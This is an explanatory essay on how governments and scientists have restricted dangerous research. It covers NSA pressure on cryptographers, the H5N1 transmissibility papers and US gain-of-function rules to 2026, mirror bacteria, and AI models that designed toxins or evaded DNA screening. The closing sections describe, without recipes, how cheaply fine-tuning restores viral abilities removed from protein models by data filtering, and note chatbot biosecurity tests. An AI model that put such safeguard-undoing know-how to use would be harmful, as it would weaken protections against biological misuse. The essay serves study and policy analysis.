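An internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine says that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even though they had found it without access to classified material, and that the technique was now "out in the open."

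In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He argued that articles on encryption came under the arms-export rules and that authors might face prosecution. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative, though the NSA was considering the same legal argument internally.

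Hellman was due to speak at an IEEE conference that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought the talks were legal but warned him that the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Schwartz also advised against letting students present, since a long court case would be harder on them. Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

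Patent law gave officials a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can require the Patent Office to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. According to a U.S. Congress report, between 4,100 and 5,100 of these secrecy orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958. A state of emergency President Truman declared in 1950 allowed them to continue without review until March 1979.

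George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later he received a secrecy order that threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received one, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and extensive press coverage, officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Landau reports that Davida was told it had all been a "bureaucratic snafu".

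A third case shows how little the officials issuing these orders might know. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on work by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues on zero-knowledge proofs of identity. The work was an early practical form of the technique Google used in 2026 to hide its quantum attack. The order required them to notify every American who had seen the work, but they had lectured on it in three parts of the world the previous summer, including at a mathematics congress in Berkeley. Scientists and a reporter called the NSA, the order was lifted within two days, and Shamir publicly thanked the agency for its help.

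### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the week of Meyer's letter. He first had his lawyers draft a law that would let a board restrict sensitive research for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning that uncontrolled publication could seriously damage the country's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own. He asked academics to help find a compromise.

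The American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which rejected compulsory review. In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest cuts or delays, giving reasons where possible. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but they could ignore its advice too. Hellman voted for the plan, and Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that voluntary review might become compulsory, and that the private sector's weak defences against electronic spying were the greater danger.

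The sources disagree about how many papers the NSA reviewed in the first years. Wallerstein gives about 46 by 1982, and Landau gives 35. Both say that the agency objected to only two, and Wallerstein adds that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request.

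Accounts also differ on when the system ended. Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect. The Council found no lasting harm to academic research. Landau reported in 1988 that some computer scientists felt the system had a chilling effect, though relations with the agency had become fairly comfortable.

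With so few objections, the review hardly burdened researchers, but it probably gave little protection either. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get through, because reviewers and journals received manuscripts at the same time. It was also poor at spotting such work. It had approved the grant application that led to RSA because Rivest's wording was so general that, according to the internal history, "the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 it objected to new proposals by Adleman and Rivest, telling the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results would harm national security, and offered to take over the funding. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified, and the foundation funded both men itself.

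Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had experts able to judge those papers. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI proofs on a single day, more results than those reviewers would have expected in a year, on subjects no single agency understands.

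### Export rules and code as speech

*Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, reports that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. The government could still control products. In 1996, according to the National Research Council, most encryption software and hardware with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the Munitions List. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, 1/65,536 as many as a DES key.

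Software didn't fit neatly into either category. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in February 1995, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

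Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the government could not demand a licence before Bernstein published it. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the government revised its rules in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the revision as a substantial change that industry saw as a victory. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

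American export rules now exempt published research, including research on how to break encryption. Since a 2021 amendment, people who put encryption source code online have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography. The Patent Office can still impose secrecy orders, but a mathematician who doesn't want a patent can avoid them by not applying. No law makes cryptography secret from the moment it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs. This may be one reason the Trump administration in 2026 asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research instead of ordering them to.

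Under the exemption, a holder who tries to be careful by restricting access can face stricter rules than one who publishes. Posting an attack on the internet needs no licence, but showing the unpublished details to a few foreign experts can count as an export and may need one.

### What openness gave and what the agencies lost

In a memo to Schwartz defending open research, Hellman conceded that secrecy had been enormously useful in the Second World War. But he argued that circumstances had changed because businesses now stored and sent data by computer, and weak commercial encryption threatened both the economy and privacy. A report for the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, similarly argued that vulnerable civilian networks could endanger national security.

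They turned out to be right. Diffie and Landau write that public-key cryptography underlies the security of internet commerce. It lets a browser agree on a key with a shop it has never contacted, and a phone check that an update really came from its maker. Open research also lets defenders learn from attacks. The designers of the cipher that replaced DES in 2001 were able to build it to resist differential cryptanalysis because Biham and Shamir had published the technique.

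GCHQ's silence probably did little damage to any of this, because online shopping was still two decades away when Cocks wrote his paper and others rediscovered his method within four years. If nobody had done so before GCHQ released its papers in December 1997, internet commerce would have had to start without the method.

The agencies' losses are harder to measure, because an agency that identifies the messages it can no longer read also tells its targets which methods work. Wallerstein writes that the NSA feared foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or notice the weaknesses in those they already had. It also feared that open research might expose American codes, and some of the equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

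The best public evidence on whether this happened is Inman's own later assessment. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign users adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage was less than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let agencies read their messages anyway. Inman had good reason to remember the losses, so his account is fairly convincing for the early years, but it is weak evidence about the period after phones began to encrypt messages by default. When asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available. The theft of design data for the F-35 fighter had persuaded him that weak civilian security was also a military problem.

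Hellman's predictions came true, but he has some misgivings about his own part. He recalls that in the heat of the dispute he stopped asking what was right, because he thought he would never have more influence on society. Years later, watching a documentary, he recognised the same habit in the physicists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He still thinks he would have published most of what he did, but says that it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

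## Bird flu experiments and the rules on dual-use research

Thirty years after American cryptographers accepted voluntary review, the US government asked two groups of virologists to leave the methods out of their papers. They reluctantly agreed, but the plan failed within four months.

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 report for Congress, counts 615 confirmed human cases and 364 deaths by that February. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid two groups to investigate. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the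 other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 2011 each group had made a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

### Two reviews, two answers

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His dramatic account caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*.

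The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, law and security, began reviewing both papers in October. In December it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also urged the government to find a secure way to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them. The government adopted the advice. It couldn't enforce it, and had once failed to persuade a journal not to publish a worrying paper, but this time both journals chose to delay publication.

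In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments could discuss it. The pause lasted a year.

A World Health Organization (WHO) panel convened in February disagreed with the board and favoured publishing both papers in full. NIH then asked the authors for revised manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

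The two sides disagreed about what a reader could do with Fouchier's manuscript. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority calls the data "not immediately enabling", while the minority calls them "immediately and directly enabling". The majority also relied on unpublished evidence about how the virus was changing in nature, and the whole board heard a classified security briefing, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the reversal was justified. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the review process was flawed, and NIH replied. The health department that oversaw the board had also funded the research through NIH.

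*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request for redaction had delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four months and Fouchier's by about six.

### Why redaction failed

When the board first voted, its members believed the government could share the withheld details with people who needed them. By March officials had changed their minds. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told GBH in *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the board had learned there could be no system "for only some people and not others". The members now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which GBH describes as one big reason for the reversal. The board therefore faced a different choice in its second vote, and it also had new evidence.

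Export law was part of the problem. As with cryptography, the American exemption for open research didn't cover details shown only to selected people, so the two groups lost it by agreeing to limit access. The board needed export licences from both governments before foreign experts could read the revised papers at its meeting. The experts saw only paper copies and had to hand them back.

The US government could in principle have classified the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* describes classification as the only restriction federal policy allows on fundamental research. But it would have kept the details from most health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating, who had the most use for them.

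Those countries could also withhold their flu virus samples. Under a WHO agreement, governments share these samples and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service warned that some governments might see secret results as a breach and stop sending samples. Indonesia had already stopped sending them in 2007, in a dispute over access to vaccines. The majority on the board shared this worry, and also feared that the world would see the United States as hiding information that could save lives.

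Redaction also came too late to hide from capable laboratories that the experiment could work, because Fouchier had already told a conference that the virus could spread between mammals. *Nature*'s editors later ruled out redacting key details of any future paper or limiting access to selected readers.

The Dutch government went further than the Americans and insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. Once the journal had it, American free-speech law would protect publication. Fouchier replied that "we simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison. In April he applied under protest and got the licence.

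Erasmus went to court over whether publishing a paper of this kind counts as an export. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no case. That left the question unresolved. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assume they still need a licence. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need one, even though people around the world could read it within minutes.

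### Benefits, accidents and misuse

Supporters of the experiments promised two main benefits. The first was evidence that H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which gave governments a reason to prepare. A redacted paper would have provided that evidence. The second was that health laboratories could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, get an early warning of a pandemic, and decide which strains to make vaccines against. The laboratories would need the full details to do this.

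The six dissenters doubted the second benefit. They thought the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that focusing too much on the laboratory's mutations could distract people from more important ones. Surveillance was also too weak to catch a highly contagious strain before it had spread. If they were right, the published methods offered defenders little help in the near term, and even a modest risk of misuse would outweigh that help.

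That risk depended partly on the skill of whoever tried to repeat the work. The Congressional Research Service points out that they would need expertise even with the published methods, but publication helps people who could not have designed the experiments themselves.

Secrecy can keep other laboratories from repeating the work, but it can't prevent an accident in the laboratory that made the virus. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. They multiplied the small chance of a pandemic by the very large number of deaths it would cause. Fouchier answered in 2015 that, given the precautions in his laboratory, an accident of this kind should start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimated risk depends almost entirely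 on whose assumptions one accepts.

It therefore matters who does the judging. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, says that Fouchier used it when he began the project and was convinced that his work complied. No rule stopped him until he tried to publish. According to the Congressional Research Service, even NIH didn't know the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts, although it had funded the work to find out whether the virus could become more contagious.

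The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project, including on security and political questions outside their expertise. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office is independent, because both are part of the government. The commission would have suited Fouchier's situation better than an export licence, because it could have advised him before he had a dangerous result to publish.

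### What became of the promised benefits

In 2014, scientists from laboratories that advise the WHO on flu vaccines wrote that such experiments helped them assess new strains and choose which ones to prepare vaccines against. They were well placed to know, but their own field's work was in question. The benefit was indirect, because vaccine makers work from viruses found in nature.

A longer assessment, which NIH commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, appeared in 2016. It found that the experiments could reveal things that other methods could not, but that their value for surveillance was limited because animals were poorly sampled and a mutation that matters in one strain might not matter in another.

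An outbreak then tested the surveillance argument. In March 2024 American officials confirmed H5N1 in dairy cows, and genetic evidence suggested that the virus had been spreading among herds for months. A list of worrying mutations couldn't provide an early warning, because nobody was routinely testing cows. Once laboratories had samples, they could check them for mutations that earlier research had linked to spread among mammals, which helped officials judge the danger to people.

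The experiments seem to have been useful for interpreting viruses already found, but much less useful for finding them. The dissenters were largely right about this. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about a risk that was always thought to be small in any one year.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 28 March 2012, the day before the board met again. Since then it has repeatedly changed both the definition and who applies it.

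| Rule | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The funding agency, working with the researcher and institution |
| 2017 guidance | Work likely to create or enhance a pathogen that is both highly contagious and highly virulent in humans | The funding department, after a review by its own panel |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus work that could make any pathogen a pandemic threat | The researcher and institution first, then the agency, with a department-level review for pandemic threats |
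| May 2025 executive order | Work that could make any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or contagious, with significant consequences for society | Agencies suspend the work while the White House writes a new policy |
| July 2026 policy | Work with any biological agent that seeks, achieves or seriously risks one of seven dangerous outcomes | The agency, after the researcher and institution report and an independent board reviews borderline cases |

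Under the 2012 policy, NIH checked 785 projects on the listed agents and found only ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. For those ten, officials and researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include redaction. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to help identify such projects.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process based on guidance issued that year. This meant scientists no longer judged their projects alone, but the department's panel worked in private. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing the approvals or naming the reviewers, so the public could not assess who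 had made the decisions.

The pandemic and concern about American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan led to a broader policy in May 2024. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes the policy as narrower than an earlier proposal. Agencies had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

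The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts feared that its vague wording would stop fairly safe and useful studies. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but arrived on 20 July 2026, and work that NIH had flagged stayed on hold in the meantime.

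*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces a system for managing risk with a ban on federal funding. Its seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or harder to treat, resemble the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. But it drops the list of agents, and a project that meets the definition loses its funding instead of getting a safety plan. The policy would almost certainly have stopped NIH from funding the two H5N1 projects, so there would have been no methods to redact.

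Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a committee at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and a single national board has about 90 days to advise the agency. A researcher who gets an unexpectedly dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours, or risk losing federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The rule on unexpected results suits cases like Fouchier's, since van der Bruggen says Fouchier was surprised by his result.

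The hardest part will be distinguishing banned research from research that only needs a review. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome but allows work that "could potentially" lead to one, if the board is satisfied. Lipsitch says the possible interpretations range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy will be interpreted too restrictively. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

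The policy leaves large gaps. It doesn't ban privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report such work. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational biology, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that an interagency group will monitor computational work instead. Someone could therefore design a dangerous agent with an AI model, and the ban would apply only when they sought federal money to make it.

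The policy is surprisingly mild on publication. It lists information hazards among the possible harms of research but only suggests that journals consider a stricter review. In 2012 both sides of the advisory board agreed on a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The new policy doesn't create one, though researchers who withheld data on AI-designed proteins have since arranged restricted access themselves.

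Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national board and until 17 November to publish guidance. NIH said in July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until the board and the guidance were both in place. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Congress could still change who decides by passing the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would set up a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. A Senate committee approved the bill last year.

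### Mirror life

With H5N1, the argument about publication began after the experiments had succeeded. A group of biologists has tried to start the argument earlier for mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

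In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so the group feared that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants while largely escaping detection by their immune defences. Natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check either. The group expected that nobody could build such an organism for at least ten years. Some members had been working towards one and gave up that goal, which makes their warning more credible than criticism of a rival's work.

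They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the danger. By Bostrom's reasoning, the report could have given a malicious reader ideas. But no finished recipe existed, and the scientists couldn't have persuaded colleagues to drop a legitimate research goal without explaining why. Publicity suited the scientists, as it hadn't suited the board in 2011, because they wanted to stop research before it produced anything worth withholding.

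Most of the field seems to have accepted the case against mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone considers it "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists still disagree about how far research should go. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and may lead to better medicines, but research on them could also bring a complete mirror organism closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban, or at least heavily restrict, work towards mirror organisms.

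The clearest official step so far is a footnote in the July 2026 American policy. It counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't fund it. The footnote doesn't bind private funders or other governments, and for them the agreement among scientists is only a norm. Such a norm is easier to keep while the work is expensive and few laboratories could attempt it. A way to catch anyone who breaks it would also help, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

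## AI-designed molecules and proteins: findings their authors held back

Biologists warned against mirror life when nobody could yet build it. An AI model that designs molecules, however, can produce a worrying result in an afternoon, and the researcher then has to decide what to do with it.

### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how others could misuse this technology. The company's model normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the staff had it look for them instead, and in under six hours it listed about 40,000.

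Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported how easily this had happened and admitted that the possibility had never occurred to them. They withheld the molecules and the operational details, and never made the molecules. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from one author's university, called the study a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

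In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld a data hazard and published an idea hazard. They could erase the list, they wrote, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". Anyone with a comparable model could produce a similar list in the time it took them, so withholding theirs can't have added much safety. It also hardly hindered research, since hardly any honest researcher needs 40,000 untested poisons and the team did publish the useful part of the study, the warning.

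Critics doubted that there was much to warn about. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" because people have already invented so many. A malicious chemist can read about those existing weapons, which, unlike the model's suggestions, are known to work. If one in a hundred of the listed molecules were as toxic as predicted, someone would have to make and test about a hundred, on average, to find the first. Drug companies face the same problem with promising candidates, even though they have laboratories, trained chemists and no need to hide.

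A later review of AI in cancer research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, accepts that the study showed only how easily someone could redirect the model, not that the molecules were toxic. It says the redirection is hazardous whether or not these particular molecules were toxic. That slightly overstates the hazard, because a misuser would get a long list of harmless chemicals if the predictions were poor. But the predictions will improve, and few people in the industry had thought about such misuse in 2022, so the warning was worth giving even if the list was never much of a threat.

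The team also suggested that developers offer such models through a controlled online service and share code and data only on request. Three years later, another group tried a similar approach with a single paper.

### A gate around a paper

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that this software could miss some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The software's makers had mostly fixed the problem before *Science* published the finding on 2 October 2025.

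Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had found the problem two years earlier. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Horvitz said that a White House biosecurity official read an early write-up and told him he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz and Wittmann borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security, and a first repair took a week or two. The team then tested the software on a much wider range of proteins and told the industry's international association in about July 2024. A preliminary version of the paper made the weakness public that December, about 14 months after the discovery.

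Deciding what to publish took longer than the repair, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate in a Microsoft Research podcast. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some said that nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were so bad that researchers should never share such information. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, and the reviewers asked for some of the details that the team had left out.

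The authors then proposed that the journal print the paper while a third party kept the sensitive files and decided who could see them. In 2012 officials had told the board reviewing the H5N1 papers that no such system was possible. *Science* accepted the proposal, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed a tiered scheme like it before.

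The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the material. It sorts the material into tiers by how much each would help someone who wanted to do harm, and the software is in the most sensitive tier. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

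Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, told Microsoft Research that the rules start from reasons to refuse access rather than reasons to grant it. Most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to ask should get access. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. The committee gives refused applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the storage and reviews permanently, modelled on a Stanford study of AI planned to run for a hundred years. The terms allow IBBIS to release the files once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment is a sensible choice because a committee that had to ask Microsoft for money every year might find it hard to refuse applicants close to the company. The scheme is less independent in other ways, since Alexanian co-wrote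 the paper and is also a senior member of IBBIS, and applicants who dispute a refusal have to take it up with IBBIS itself.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have applied, how many got in or how long they waited, so an outsider can't tell how well the gate has worked or whether anyone uses it. Alexanian said at the launch that she hoped a number of people would get through, and that those who failed would tell IBBIS why. She also said that other groups with hazardous results were already discussing a similar process.

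At least one other team now works in a similar way. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests how readily AI chatbots help with dangerous biology. Its evaluation code is public, but the team shares the test questions only with verified researchers and reviews each request individually. The team does not release any of the AI-generated protein sequences that pass its checks, even to those researchers.

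The paper also became more open during the long argument. Alexanian points out that the version printed in October 2025 contains a good deal that the preliminary one left out. The authors had asked whether each piece of material would help a malicious person more than the tools already available to everyone, and much of it wouldn't. Researchers who had read earlier warnings about AI and biology told her this one was far more convincing because it included data.

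The files will also lose value with age. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part in the study, said when the paper came out that the AI tools it used were already two years old. He wants the study repeated every six months. If that happens, the oldest files will soon be of little use to attackers, and IBBIS will have to show that it does release them.

### Models that never saw the viruses

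Developers can also try to prevent a model from producing dangerous output by leaving some data out of its training. Biological AI models learn from huge collections of DNA or protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the living world, but its developers left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and change them.

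The omission clearly weakened ESM3-open's predictions about viruses while hardly affecting its other predictions. In 2025 Black and colleagues tested whether the effect of such an omission lasts by training Evo 2 further on the kind of data it had missed, and some of its worrying abilities improved. But there was no version of Evo 2 trained on all the data to compare it with, so nobody could say how much of the lost ability had come back.

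Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, settled this for a different family of models by building both versions themselves. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), some on all available proteins and others on all except those from viruses. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored from −1 to 1 on how well the ranking matched laboratory results.

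| Proteins tested | Gain from smallest to largest model, trained on everything | Same gain, trained without viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The models trained without virus data got only 36% of the improvement on viral proteins that greater size would otherwise have brought, but practically all of it elsewhere. This is an impressive way to remove one ability and leave the rest alone. It also works better on larger models, because they would otherwise have more of that ability.

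The team then trained the weakened models further on the missing proteins. This restored almost all of their performance and, for the largest model, cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose faster than model size, with a model 20 times larger costing at least 30 times as much to restore. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the team's biggest would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, which might deter an amateur but not a company or a government. The estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, although most of the data is public.

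These results come from one family of models, with a single training run for each version, and the team stopped training much earlier than the family's original developers had. Longer training would probably have widened the gap. The tests also measured how well the models make predictions about viral proteins. That skill differs from an ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to estimate one from the other.

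*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found a similar pattern with the same safeguard in models trained on text. None of the defences it tested, including removing dangerous material from the training data, withstood determined attackers who combined different attacks.

Maiwald and colleagues' main finding, that a common safeguard is easy to undo, is itself an information hazard. They published it because developers who rely on the safeguard need to know, but withheld the models, the prepared data and the code for the further training. Urbina and colleagues had divided their results in much the same way.

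Leaving data out of training also hinders legitimate virus research. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for genome models on virus research, found that training on data from many kinds of virus helps, and can partly make up for a model's small size. A vaccine designer who wants to know which mutations matter needs the skill that the omission removes. The harm to such researchers depends on whether the model is open-weight. If it is, a virologist can restore the missing ability for the same $80 as anybody else, so the omission does little harm to honest users but also gives the public little protection. If the model stays on a company's servers, users can't restore the ability themselves, and the company has to decide whether to give virologists a separate version.

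### Keeping back an output or an ability

Alexanian asked what the files at IBBIS would add to tools that everyone already has, and the same question helps compare the three cases. Urbina's list would have saved a capable misuser about six hours. The IBBIS files would save more time, because they include the results of tests that manufacturers and software makers ran on their own systems and that an outsider couldn't easily repeat, so there is more reason to guard them. They are also useful to people who build screening software, so running a committee is worth the trouble, rather than deleting them.

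Leaving data out of training could in principle prevent far more harm than either, because it applies to every question a user might ask, and it needs no committee. But it binds only the developer who chooses it. This is the unilateralist's curse again: if one group leaves out the viruses and another releases an equally good model with them, the first group has only inconvenienced its own users. Restraint is rare so far. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. A review by the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 13 tools risky enough to need immediate action, eight of them open source.

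Developers can limit an ability to certain users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer training technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can cut that part out of the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. This would give virologists what they need, but somebody could steal the complete version. A developer would avoid that risk by leaving the data out of training from the start.

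*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes controlling access to whole models, much as IBBIS controls access to files. It sorts tools by risk and suggests how to decide who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify their identity. NTI sees a second benefit in controlling access, since developers can then monitor how people use their tools. IBBIS can't monitor how someone uses a file after sending it.

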